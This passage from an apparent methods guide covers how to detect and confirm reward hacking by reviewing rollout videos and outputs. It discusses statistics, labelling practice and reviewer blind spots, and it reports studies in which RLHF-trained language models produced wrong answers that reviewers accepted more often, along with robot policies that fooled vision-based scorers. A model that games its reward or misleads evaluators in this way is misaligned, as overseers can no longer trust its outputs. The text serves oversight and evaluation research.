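Here $m$ is the number of clips from each seed, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a reviewer watches 300 clips, ten from each of 30 seeds, with $\rho=0.1$. The design effect is 1.9, so the 300 clips carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. If the reviewer finds no hacking, its prevalence could still be up to 1.9%, compared with 1% if the clips were independent. If $\rho$ were 1, the 300 clips would carry only as much information as 30 independent ones. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering where it matters.

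Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2. The company generated five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in total, and reported four prompts with an answer more harmful than a reference refusal. For one of those prompts, about half of the answers went wrong, so its five answers were clearly not independent. Anthropic didn't report how many answers were harmful in total, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer.

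The same problem arises with whole training runs. In one set of 20 runs covering two tasks, two learned rewards and two training algorithms, Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures increased in 11. A reviewer could watch hundreds of clips from one of the other nine and conclude there was no problem. To account for this variation between runs, the team resampled training runs as well as rollouts when calculating its margins of error.

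Published examples are often even less representative, because researchers choose the best checkpoint, the best run or the most striking picture. A hand-picked video of an exploit shows that it can happen, but not how often. A video of a success is weaker evidence when it is hand-picked, because a policy that usually cheats may sometimes succeed. Luo and colleagues avoided this kind of selection in one figure by using the first seed in their test set, whatever happened in it, though that shows only one starting situation.

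### Behaviours too rare to find by watching

Some behaviours are so rare that no practical number of clips would show them. To study behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000, *PosteriorBench* (2026) generated 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts, enough to expect about 500 examples per prompt. A person reading one answer a second would need 19 months without a break to finish one prompt. It used a small model and defined each behaviour as a text pattern that a program could find.

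Other recent methods try to use fewer samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity to pick out partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare behaviour, and periodically shift computation towards them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a stated distribution lead to severe responses. The researchers found that these estimates agreed closely with plain sampling wherever they ran both, but they did not validate the estimates for much rarer events.

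Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of prompts. They estimate the probability that each prompt produces the behaviour, even if no answer has shown it yet. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only 1 in $n$ prompts exceeds, they assume that

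$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

As an invented example, suppose the level $Q$ is 0.01% for 1 in 100 prompts and 0.1% for 1 in 1,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by 0.75. Two more such increases bring it to 3.9, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

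When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but the result can depend heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test.

All these methods need a program or another model that recognises the behaviour. They can estimate how common a known exploit is, but they can't discover one that nobody has thought of.

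### Exploit types nobody has seen yet

A reviewer who has already found several kinds of exploit can estimate how much remains undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, gives the probability that the next clip will show a new type:

$$\hat M=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of clips viewed and $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. If any one of these clips had been viewed last, it would have shown a new type only if no other clip contained the same type. This is true of a fraction $f_1/n$ of the clips, so the next clip should have about the same chance of showing a new type.

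Suppose someone watches 200 rollouts of a robot opening a drawer, and each shows at most one exploit:

| What the clip shows | Clips |
|---|---|
| No exploit | 160 |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 25 |
| Stops with the gripper beside the handle | 8 |
| Blocks the camera | 4 |
| Three other exploits, once each | 3 |

The estimate is 3/200, or 1.5%. *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to finding software bugs, uses the inverse of this estimate as the expected wait for a new type, about 67 more clips here.

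The estimate is useful even if the reviewer has found no exploits. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that when testing has revealed no errors, the estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal one. A reviewer can do the same with videos by sorting all the behaviour, including harmless behaviour, into types. A new exploit would be a new type, so the chance of seeing one can't exceed the chance of seeing a new type.

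With few clips, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for $N$ independent samples. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no larger than

$$\frac1N+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

For 200 clips and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is 36 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for an estimate of 1.5%. The margin is this wide because it has to hold for every possible mix of types, and the usual error is much smaller. The reviewer in the example saw three types exactly once, but by chance might easily have seen one or six, which would put the estimate at 0.5% or 3%.

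The clips must also be a random, independent sample. Choosing the highest-scoring clips changes which types appear. Repeating a seed can make the estimate too low, because a strange exploit that would have been seen once can then be seen ten times in near-identical clips. The estimate also leaves out any exploit the reviewer doesn't notice, for instance because the camera angle hides it.

The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewer divides the types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used a related measure in *Blind-Spot Mass* on data from wearable motion sensors. They sorted the recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 types by adding the sensor's tilt, and into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. Each refinement increased the estimated share of behaviour with too few examples. In the drawer example, dividing the eight gripper clips by which side of the handle the gripper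 stopped on might leave one side with a single clip, raising the estimate from 1.5% to 2%. Two reviewers should therefore agree on how finely to divide types before comparing their estimates.

The estimate applies only to the checkpoint that produced the clips, because further training can change which exploits occur.

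## Viewing and labelling: criteria, camera views and disagreement between reviewers

All of these estimates assume that reviewers label clips correctly, which depends on what they can see and how precisely they know what to look for. Rocamonde and colleagues published an early labelling procedure in 2023. Current studies do more, but their humanoid tasks show most of the decisions involved in labelling.

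### The humanoid study's procedure

For each of eight poses, the team took the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs and recorded 100 rollouts. One of the paper's authors watched the videos and sorted them by how long the robot held the pose: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the 100 timesteps. A rollout counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least 50 timesteps.

The team wrote conditions for each pose, including these:

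| Pose | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | Both knees touch the floor, and the robot is not losing its balance or kneeling in the air | 100% |
| Hands on hips | The robot stands with both hands on the base of its hips, not on its chest | 64% |
| Arms crossed | The robot stands with its arms crossed; hands that only touch do not count | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | Only one leg touches the floor, and the robot keeps its balance | 0% |

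The other four poses (standing up, raising both arms, the lotus position and the splits) also reached 100%, so the robot learned five of the eight.

The extra conditions for kneeling matter because CLIP scored one frame at a time, and a robot in mid-fall can briefly have the same outline as a kneeling one. The rule about half the timesteps also excludes most of these moments.

Rocamonde and colleagues call their procedure "very basic" and say it might be biased, so they published videos for others to check. The rater had a stake in the result, and with only one rater there was no way to measure disagreement. The cut-off for success is also ambiguous. The main text counts a rollout as a success at 50 steps, but the caption to the raw labels requires more than 50. Since 50 was one of the five options, a rollout given that label could count either way.

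Because the team chose the checkpoint with the highest reward, the success rates are also less typical of an ordinary training run.

### Writing the criteria first

Reviewers who write their criteria after watching may fit them to whatever the policy does. Someone who has just seen fifty robots crouch on one knee may start to count that as kneeling.

The criteria still need testing on a few rollouts. For each task, *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing robot training data, used two rollouts to check the success criteria and the names of the task's stages. In a test on 100 rollouts, vague or wrong criteria made the system's reviews worse and led it to send more rollouts for further review. This is only indirect evidence about human reviewers, but they also have to guess when the criteria are vague.

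It helps to ask reviewers several narrow questions instead of one broad one. In *SC3-Eval* (2026), reviewers scored robot videos on three separate yes-or-no criteria. For each failure, they also recorded whether the robot had failed to follow the instruction, lift the object or place it. The first category would cover a robot that handled the wrong object, a detail that a plain "failed" would hide. But a fixed list has no place for a new exploit, so reviewers also need an "other" option and room to describe what they saw.

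Reviewers agree less often on finer labels. Two experts who labelled 500 rollouts for *RoboLineage* agreed on the outcome 97.0% of the time and on the main stage at which the robot failed 91.0% of the time.

### Whole rollouts and a second camera

Watching only the end of a rollout saves time and often works when the instruction describes a final state. For *PROVE* (2026), which tests an automatic evaluator of mobile robots, the main annotator usually judged a rollout from the starting scene and final frames from several cameras, and could watch a full replay in ambiguous cases. A second annotator relabelled 1,000 random rollouts and agreed on 95.4% of them.

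Final frames can't show whether a humanoid knelt for most of the rollout or only at the end. They can also hide how the policy reached its result, which is often where an exploit becomes visible. A reviewer who doesn't yet know what to look for should therefore watch the whole rollout.

The reviewer also needs a camera view that the scorer doesn't have, because framing exploits can fool people too, as one did with the judges of the simulated hand in 2017. In the humanoid study, the simulator's original camera moved with the robot and made some tasks impossible to evaluate, so the team replaced it with a fixed camera, angled slightly down, which also supplied CLIP's frames. If the rater's videos came from that camera too, a pose that looked right only from there could have fooled both the rater and CLIP. The better view may also explain some of the rise in kneeling success from 91% to 100%.

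In a simulator, reviewers can add a camera view after the rollout if someone has saved the positions of the robot and the objects. On a physical robot, the second camera has to be running during the rollout. A generated video has no other view, so reviewers won't be able to answer some questions about it.

### Hiding the score, then revealing it

On the first pass, a reviewer should see the instruction and the video but not the score, because a reviewer who sees that a rollout scored 5 out of 5 may look for reasons to agree. The annotators for *PROVE* and *RoboLineage* worked without seeing the automatic verdicts.

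Reviewers can also guess the answer from other clues. If they know that a clip comes from late in training, they may expect it to be better or to contain an exploit. In *SC3-Eval*, reviewers saw real and generated videos mixed in random order, all at the same resolution. The researchers also removed the source from file names and didn't tell reviewers how many videos came from each source.

Once the first label is fixed, the reviewer can use the score on a second pass to find false positives. If the scorer rates individual frames, the reviewer can also see what the robot was doing when the reward rose. A successful rollout with a low score should be checked again too, because the reviewer may have missed something. Any new label should be recorded beside the first one instead of replacing it, so that others can see how often the reviewer changed a label after seeing the score.

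Reviewing disputed clips can reveal errors in the checks normally treated as the true outcome, as well as in a scorer. In *PROVE*, the evaluator and the simulator's built-in success checks disagreed on 8,677 rollouts. Annotators watched these videos without seeing either verdict and sided with the evaluator in 95.4% of cases. Reviewing only disagreements misses rollouts that both systems got wrong.

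### Recording "unclear" separately

Some clips don't contain enough evidence for a label. If a reviewer finds 5 exploits, 80 real successes and 15 unclear clips in a batch of 100, the share of exploits is somewhere between 5% and 20%. Making the reviewer guess on the 15 unclear clips would hide both that uncertainty and the need for a better camera.

People may avoid a middle option unless it has a clear definition. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), operators labelled 2,518 robot rollouts as successful, suboptimal or failed, and used "suboptimal" for only 3.5% of them. That label meant partial success rather than doubt, so it is only loosely comparable to "unclear". A usable rule might be to choose "unclear" whenever the video doesn't show something the criteria require, such as whether the toy monkey is touching the towel. Reviewers can then check those clips from a second camera view or pass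 them to a second reviewer.

### Measuring agreement

Two reviewers can agree on most clips simply because most clips contain nothing unusual. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of clips on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

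Suppose two reviewers watch the same 100 clips and each flags 10 as exploits, but only 5 of these are the same clips. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so $p_o=0.90$. If each had flagged 10% of clips at random, both would flag 1% and neither would flag 81%, so $p_e=0.82$. This gives

$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.44$$

If each reviewer had instead flagged half of the clips, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. High raw agreement is therefore weak evidence of reliable labelling when exploits are rare.

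The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many exploits both reviewers missed. If every flag is correct, each reviewer found half of the exploits that the other found, which suggests that each has a sensitivity of about 50%. The ten exploits each reviewer found would then be about half of the total, so the batch would contain about 20, five more than the 15 they found together. This assumes that the reviewers miss clips independently. If both tend to miss the same difficult clips, the true total is higher.

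Agreement also doesn't prove that reviewers are right about the robot. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), two people labelled generated videos of a surgical robot and agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.81 (another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement). But the policies' success rates were on average 14 percentage points higher in the generated videos than on the real robot.

### Where taste ends and an exploit begins

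Agreement is usually lower for images, especially when reviewers choose the one they prefer. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of images and could declare a tie. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), people compared 160 pairs. Annotators for *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) graded how much better one set of images was than another. The table compares agreement in these three studies with agreement among the robot experts. Studies with more than two reviewers often use Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's.

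| Study | What reviewers judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboLineage* | Outcome, stage of failure and how to use the rollout | 90.0% on all three together | 0.86 |
| *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* | Preferred image | Unanimous on 73.8% of pairs | 0.69 |
| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | Preferred image or a tie | 83.8% when neither reviewer called a tie | 0.49 |
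| *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* | How much better one set was | Varied by prompt | 0.33 to 0.58 |

The tasks and answer options differ, so these values can't be used to rank the reviewers. Low agreement on a preference doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers made mistakes. In the last study, reviewers disagreed completely on some prompts for which both models had produced relevant images. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) found the same pattern on a larger scale, with people agreeing less when two image generators were of similar quality. Its annotators could consider both how attractive an image was and how well it matched the prompt, and it had no fixed standard for a correct preference.

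One workable rule is to label an output as an exploit only if it earns a high reward while failing something that the prompt or the written criteria require. A reviewer's dislike of the output isn't enough. If the prompt asks for six turtles, a picture of eight with "six" written above them fails, even if it is attractive. Vivid colours in a picture of wolves are a matter of taste if the prompt didn't ask for muted ones. If the prompt asks for a grey, foggy morning, an image with vivid colours fails the task.

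Reviewers can apply this rule more consistently if they answer the two questions separately. For *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three annotators judged each of 918,315 image pairs on four dimensions instead of giving one overall preference. Separate answers can show that reviewers agree the turtles are missing even when they disagree about colour.

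### Why reviewers miss rare exploits

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the effect in baggage screening and in detecting driving hazards. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also found it using moving displays, which makes it the closest of these studies to watching video.

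Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes how his team slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a Boston hospital's normal work, at one or two a week. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the images.

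*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were about as able to tell targets from other items at low prevalence as at medium prevalence, but they wanted more evidence before answering "present". This shift was larger when prevalence was lower, and both professionals and novices showed it. There were signs of publication bias, so the average effect may be too large. The studies used letters, X-rays and similar images, so the miss rates may not carry over to videos of agents.

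Telling reviewers to slow down is probably not enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed remedies, including a forced delay before answering and showing each image in two halves. Having two people search helped in some studies but not in others.

Becker and colleagues had more success by mixing in known targets. People searched 250 displays for a letter T, which was present in 10% of them. When the team added 50 displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer, people found more of the targets in the original 250. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the added displays.

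For a review of rollouts, the equivalent is to mix in clips of as many kinds of known exploit as possible. These clips also measure reviewer sensitivity directly. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted clips, the estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. That estimate applies only to exploits like the planted ones, and the planted clips must not count towards prevalence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method raised false alarms, but here a false alarm only means watching the clip again.

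Ranking clips by score may help for the same reason, if exploits are common enough among the top-ranked clips that the reviewer keeps expecting them.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect (more misses when targets are rare) when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that nothing was there. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories can instead widen a category as its members become rarer, so a reviewer might start to flag slightly awkward grasps as exploits. Fixed criteria should limit this, and relabelling some early clips at the end of a session would show whether it had happened.

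#### Fatigue and second viewings

Mind wandering may explain much of the problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each, and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. The team thinks rarity also has some effect of its own. Short sessions with breaks are a sensible response, but the study didn't test them.

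A second viewing can catch lapses of this kind. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people miss 5% to 10% of clearly visible targets, and that missing a target once tends not to affect the chance of missing it again. If a reviewer catches 70% of exploits in one viewing and misses the rest at random, two viewings catch $1-0.3^2$, or 91%.

Some misses are not random, however. In one experiment in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed the same target on both searches almost twice as often as chance would predict. An exploit that the camera hides is an extreme case, because the reviewer will miss it however often they watch the same video, so it is better to use a different camera for the second viewing.

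### Outputs that mislead the reviewer

Training can also make failures harder to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human judgments. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

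Training barely improved correctness, but people accepted more of the outputs. They accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% afterwards. For wrong answers to questions, the acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, because people spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

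For programs, reviewer sensitivity fell from about 70% to 52%, so a reviewer would have to read about a third more samples to have the same chance of finding a rare exploit.

Wen and colleagues noticed that people mostly check code with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test that a reviewer wrote. These programs were also harder to read, which made reviewers rely on tests even more. The reviewers missed the same errors as the reward, much like people who watch a robot only through the camera used to score it. Tests with large or unusual inputs would give them a separate check, as a second camera would.

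#### A later check of the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later cast doubt on how often ordinary training has this effect, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They re-ran the question-answering experiment and noticed that about 98% of the trained model's answers chose the same option, which was A in some runs and B in others. Wen's team had not known about this. The pattern led the investigators to the code, which cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. Training therefore gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly, which made it more likely to learn to sound correct instead.

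In this case, people noticed a fault in the outputs before they knew its cause. A single answer of "B" looks normal, so a reader could find the pattern only by comparing many answers.

The investigators then restored the passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they cut the passages again as a control and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking didn't return, so the choice of model or the new prompt must have mattered too.

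The critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the program had shortened roughly a third of the prompts, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen's team replied in the same piece that shortened inputs are common in practice and that real reviewers often lack time to check a long source.

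The human results still matter to someone reviewing samples, because people accepted more wrong outputs after training, whatever caused the model to produce them. We don't know how often a well-built training run would have the same effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds some evidence that training a model to please people has side effects. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, but empty rhetoric and unverified claims became more common. That experiment didn't measure whether reviewers became worse at spotting errors.

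More time and access to the source should help with text, since the correct answers in the question-answering study came from people who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not test how much extra time their reviewers would have needed. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it, because a shopper, for example, may like a confident recommendation but regret the purchase later. Models trained on these ratings did better than models trained on ratings given immediately. A reviewer of robot videos can do something similar by watching on after the reward arrives, to see whether the lid stays on the pot when the gripper lets go.

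## Confirming that a suspicious clip is an exploit

A failed rollout with a high score is only a suspected exploit. The policy may lack skill, the scorer may have made a random mistake, or the instruction may allow what the robot did. Four questions help to separate these explanations, and it makes sense to ask them in this order because each takes more work than the one before:

1. Did the clip score high?
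2. Does the score fall when someone removes the suspected cue?
3. Does the behaviour recur across seeds?
4. Did it become more common during training?

| Explanation | Score | Without the cue | Other seeds | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled policy | Low | Hardly changes | Many kinds of failure | Usually becomes rarer |
| Noisy scorer | High by chance | Rises or falls | Similar clips score low | No trend |
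| Ambiguous instruction | High | Stays high until someone rewords the instruction | Recurs | May grow |
| Scoring error that the policy hasn't exploited | High | Falls | Recurs | No growth |
| Exploit | High | Falls | Recurs | Grows |

### Checking the score

Training doesn't encourage a failure that scores low, however strange it looks. In the 20,992 drawer rollouts that Luo and colleagues ranked by score, Robometer gave an average of 0.70 to wrong-object failures, 0.65 to successes and 0.14 to other failures. So a clip of the arm missing both drawers is normally a plain failure, but one of it opening the wrong drawer is worth checking as a possible exploit.

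Scoring the same clip again can expose random errors if the scorer's answers vary between requests. Some scorers give the same answer every time. For example, when Luo and colleagues rescored 32 stored rollouts on a second software installation, every score matched exactly. With a scorer like that, the reviewer has to score similar clips instead, such as ones from neighbouring starting positions, to see whether the high score was a fluke.

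### Removing the cue

If one feature of a clip seems to have produced its score, the direct test is to remove only that feature and score the clip again. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) did this with writing in images. They collected 1,162 photographs of an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They made a second version of each photograph by painting over the word in the colour of the note, and a third by adding the word back digitally. Models had to classify each picture as showing either the object or the thing named on the note.

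| Model | Correct with the word covered | Correct with the handwritten word | Correct with the word added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The last column controls for the other ways that painting over a word changes the picture. The errors came back when the word did, so the word was causing them.

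A blank patch can itself look odd, so *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaces the writing with words unrelated to the image or the question. It does this twice, with different words, and checks whether the model's answers agree. It reports a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1%. The edit rarely does damage, but it doesn't always undo the effect of the writing, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the writing was harmless.

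#### Moving the camera

The equivalent test for a framing exploit is to score the same rollout from another camera. The result is harder to interpret because many scorers give different results from different views even when nothing is wrong. Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, scored a single moment of a simulated grasping task from six cameras and got substantially different scores. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that switching to a second view of the same rollout changed the total reward by 18.5% with one reward model and 3.2% with another.

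Robometer has this weakness too. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to a cube-picking task. Giving it information about the camera's geometry reduced its error under a changed field of view by about 21%, compared with adapting it on images alone.

A reviewer can allow for the ordinary effect of a new view by putting some real successes through the same change:

$$D=(s_{\text{old}}-s_{\text{new}})_{\text{suspect}}-(s_{\text{old}}-s_{\text{new}})_{\text{success}}$$

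Here $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the average scores from the original and new cameras. Suppose the suspected exploits fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and the real successes from 0.9 to 0.7. Then $D=0.6-0.2=0.4$, so most of the drop in the suspected exploits' scores is specific to those clips. If $D$ were near zero, the new view would be lowering both groups' scores by about the same amount.

#### Changing the instruction or an object

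A reviewer who suspects that the scorer ignores part of the instruction can keep the same video and change the instruction, as Luo and colleagues did with Robometer. RoboReward did no better on the same test. Given the instruction "open the top drawer", the model gave an average score of 4.91 out of 5 to videos of the arm opening the middle drawer and 4.83 to videos of the arm opening the top drawer.

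The team also replaced the nearly red decoy cube with a blue one. Robometer's average score for stacking the nearly red decoy was 0.52 or 0.67, depending on where the cube had started, but only 0.12 or 0.17 for stacking the blue one. The high scores for the wrong cube therefore depended on its resemblance to the target.

If the score stays high after the edit, the clip may still be an exploit, because the reviewer may have removed the wrong cue or only one of several. If the score falls, the reviewer also needs a control clip that goes through the same processing with the cue left in, like the one Luo and colleagues used to test their re-rendered reward.

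### Repeating the behaviour across seeds

An exploit should recur across different starting situations and across separate training runs.

A single starting situation can mislead in either direction. Luo and colleagues compared 2,560 matched pairs of rollouts from before and after training. In 45 pairs a success became a wrong-object failure, and in 50 the reverse happened. A reviewer who watched only one of these pairs could have concluded that training made the policy better or worse, depending on the pair. The overall increase was visible only across many pairs.

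Repeating the whole training run takes a lot of compute, but it also tests whether the policy lacks skill. Luo and colleagues trained eight policies on Robometer's scores and eight on the simulator's reward, all from the same initial policy and with the same number of rollouts. Wrong-object failures rose by 7.4 to 13.5 points in every Robometer run, while the changes in the other group ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. If these failures came from a lack of skill, they should have been about as common in both groups.

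All eight Robometer runs had larger increases than any of the others. There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 runs into two groups of eight, and if the reward made no difference, each would be equally likely. Only two of them separate the runs this completely, one in each direction, so the probability of such a result is

$$\frac{2}{\binom{16}{8}}=\frac{2}{12{,}870}\approx0.0002$$

Testing only a few policies can exaggerate an effect. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) tests a safety score from a vision-language model, using four camera views of the same simulated moments. From the agent's own viewpoint, the measured effect shrank from −0.800 with three policies to −0.447 with ten, but it was still much larger than from the other three cameras, where it ranged from −0.049 to −0.137.

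### Measuring growth during training

A scorer may already overrate a behaviour before training starts. To separate this from what training adds, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the gap

$$g(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

where $\hat J$ is the policy's average score and $J$ is its average true quality. Subtracting the initial policy's gap, $g(\pi_0)$, leaves the growth. Suppose the average score rises from 60 to 80 while true quality rises from 50 to 55. The gap grows from 10 to 25, so 15 points of it appeared during training. The calculation only makes sense if both quantities use the same scale. Where they don't, a reviewer can count how often the behaviour occurs at several checkpoints.

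Luo and colleagues did this for policies that had already trained on learned rewards. They compared Robometer with a combined reward, which multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a classifier trained on the simulator's records of success. Each figure below is an average change over five runs, in percentage points. Each training round used 126 rollouts.

| Training round | Success, Robometer | Wrong-object failures, Robometer | Wrong-object failures, combined reward |
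|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 | −0.6 |

The early changes are small enough to be noise. The steady rise under one reward but not the other is better evidence than any single row.

For models that answer questions about images, Yao and colleagues compare two rates. The first is the share of all answers after training that count as reward hacking. The second, the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate, is the same share among only the answers that earned more reward than the model's answers did before reinforcement learning. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are hacks, and 400 answers earn more reward than before, including 200 hacks. The two rates are then 30% and 50%, which shows that the gains in reward are concentrated among the hacks.

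Yao and colleagues found this pattern with several rewards and model sizes, and concluded that training creates new failures. Their measure supports a slightly weaker claim, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier answer was already a hack. A refusal that became a higher-scoring refusal would count as newly rewarded. Labelling both answers in each pair would show which failures are new.

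### Ruling out an ambiguous instruction

If the instruction is unclear, the scorer may be based on one reasonable reading of it and the reviewer's judgement on another. The reviewer can check by showing the instruction and the opening frame to someone who hasn't seen the clip and asking what would count as success. If that person describes what the robot did, the instruction needs rewording before anyone calls the behaviour an exploit.

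Ambiguity and reward hacking can also occur together. Yao and colleagues trained models on clear questions and on ambiguous ones, where it was debatable whether to answer or refuse. For their smallest model, ambiguous questions raised the share of answers that counted as reward hacking by 5.5 percentage points with the simplest reward, and by 9.0 points with the reward for mentioning visual evidence. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to the rewards rather than the difficulty of the questions. But another model labelled the answers, and its labels are probably least reliable on ambiguous questions. Counting ambiguous cases separately keeps them from inflating the estimate for clear ones.

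### A robot arm that lined up with the camera

Three Stanford students applied most of these tests to a simulated robot arm in 2025. Their course report studies reward hacking in only one environment, and training on the task took about 35 hours, which limited how many runs they could do. The report is still a clear example of how to go from suspecting an exploit to measuring it.

The arm had to move its gripper to a red sphere. Gemma-3, an open vision-language model from Google, looked at an image of the scene and gave the reward. The students knew about the simulated hand from 2017 that only seemed to grasp objects. They predicted that this arm would stop with its gripper in front of or behind the sphere, where the gripper and sphere would overlap in the image.

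#### Testing the scorer before training

The students first placed the gripper at different distances from the sphere and compared Gemma-3's scores with how close the gripper was. A correlation of 1 would mean that score and closeness rose together perfectly.

| Position of the gripper relative to the sphere | Correlation between score and closeness |
|---|---|
| To one side, at the same depth | 0.6 |
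| In front or behind, along the camera's line of sight | −0.2 |
| Random | 0.1 |

The scorer could estimate the distance between the gripper and the sphere across the screen, but not in depth. Training on these scores would reward a policy for lining up with the sphere but give it little incentive to reach it.

Part of the problem may lie in the prompt. The students' published version asks for the distance "in pixels", which is a distance across the screen. It also tells the model that if the sphere isn't visible, it must be hidden behind the gripper, so the gripper is probably close. Under that rule, an arm that blocks the camera's view gets a good score even if the sphere is far behind it. The students attribute the errors to the model's poor perception of depth. Rescoring the same images with a prompt that asks for the distance in space would show how much was due to the wording.

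#### Watching and measuring the trained arm

After training, the students watched the arm's trajectories and saw the behaviour they had predicted. They then recorded where the gripper ended up for 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight. Only 7% of attempts succeeded, with success defined as finishing within 0.05 units of the target.

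The corridor is what separates this exploit from a plain failure. Let $\mathbf d$ be the displacement from the target to the gripper, and $\mathbf c$ a vector of length 1 along the camera's line of sight. The error then splits into two parts:

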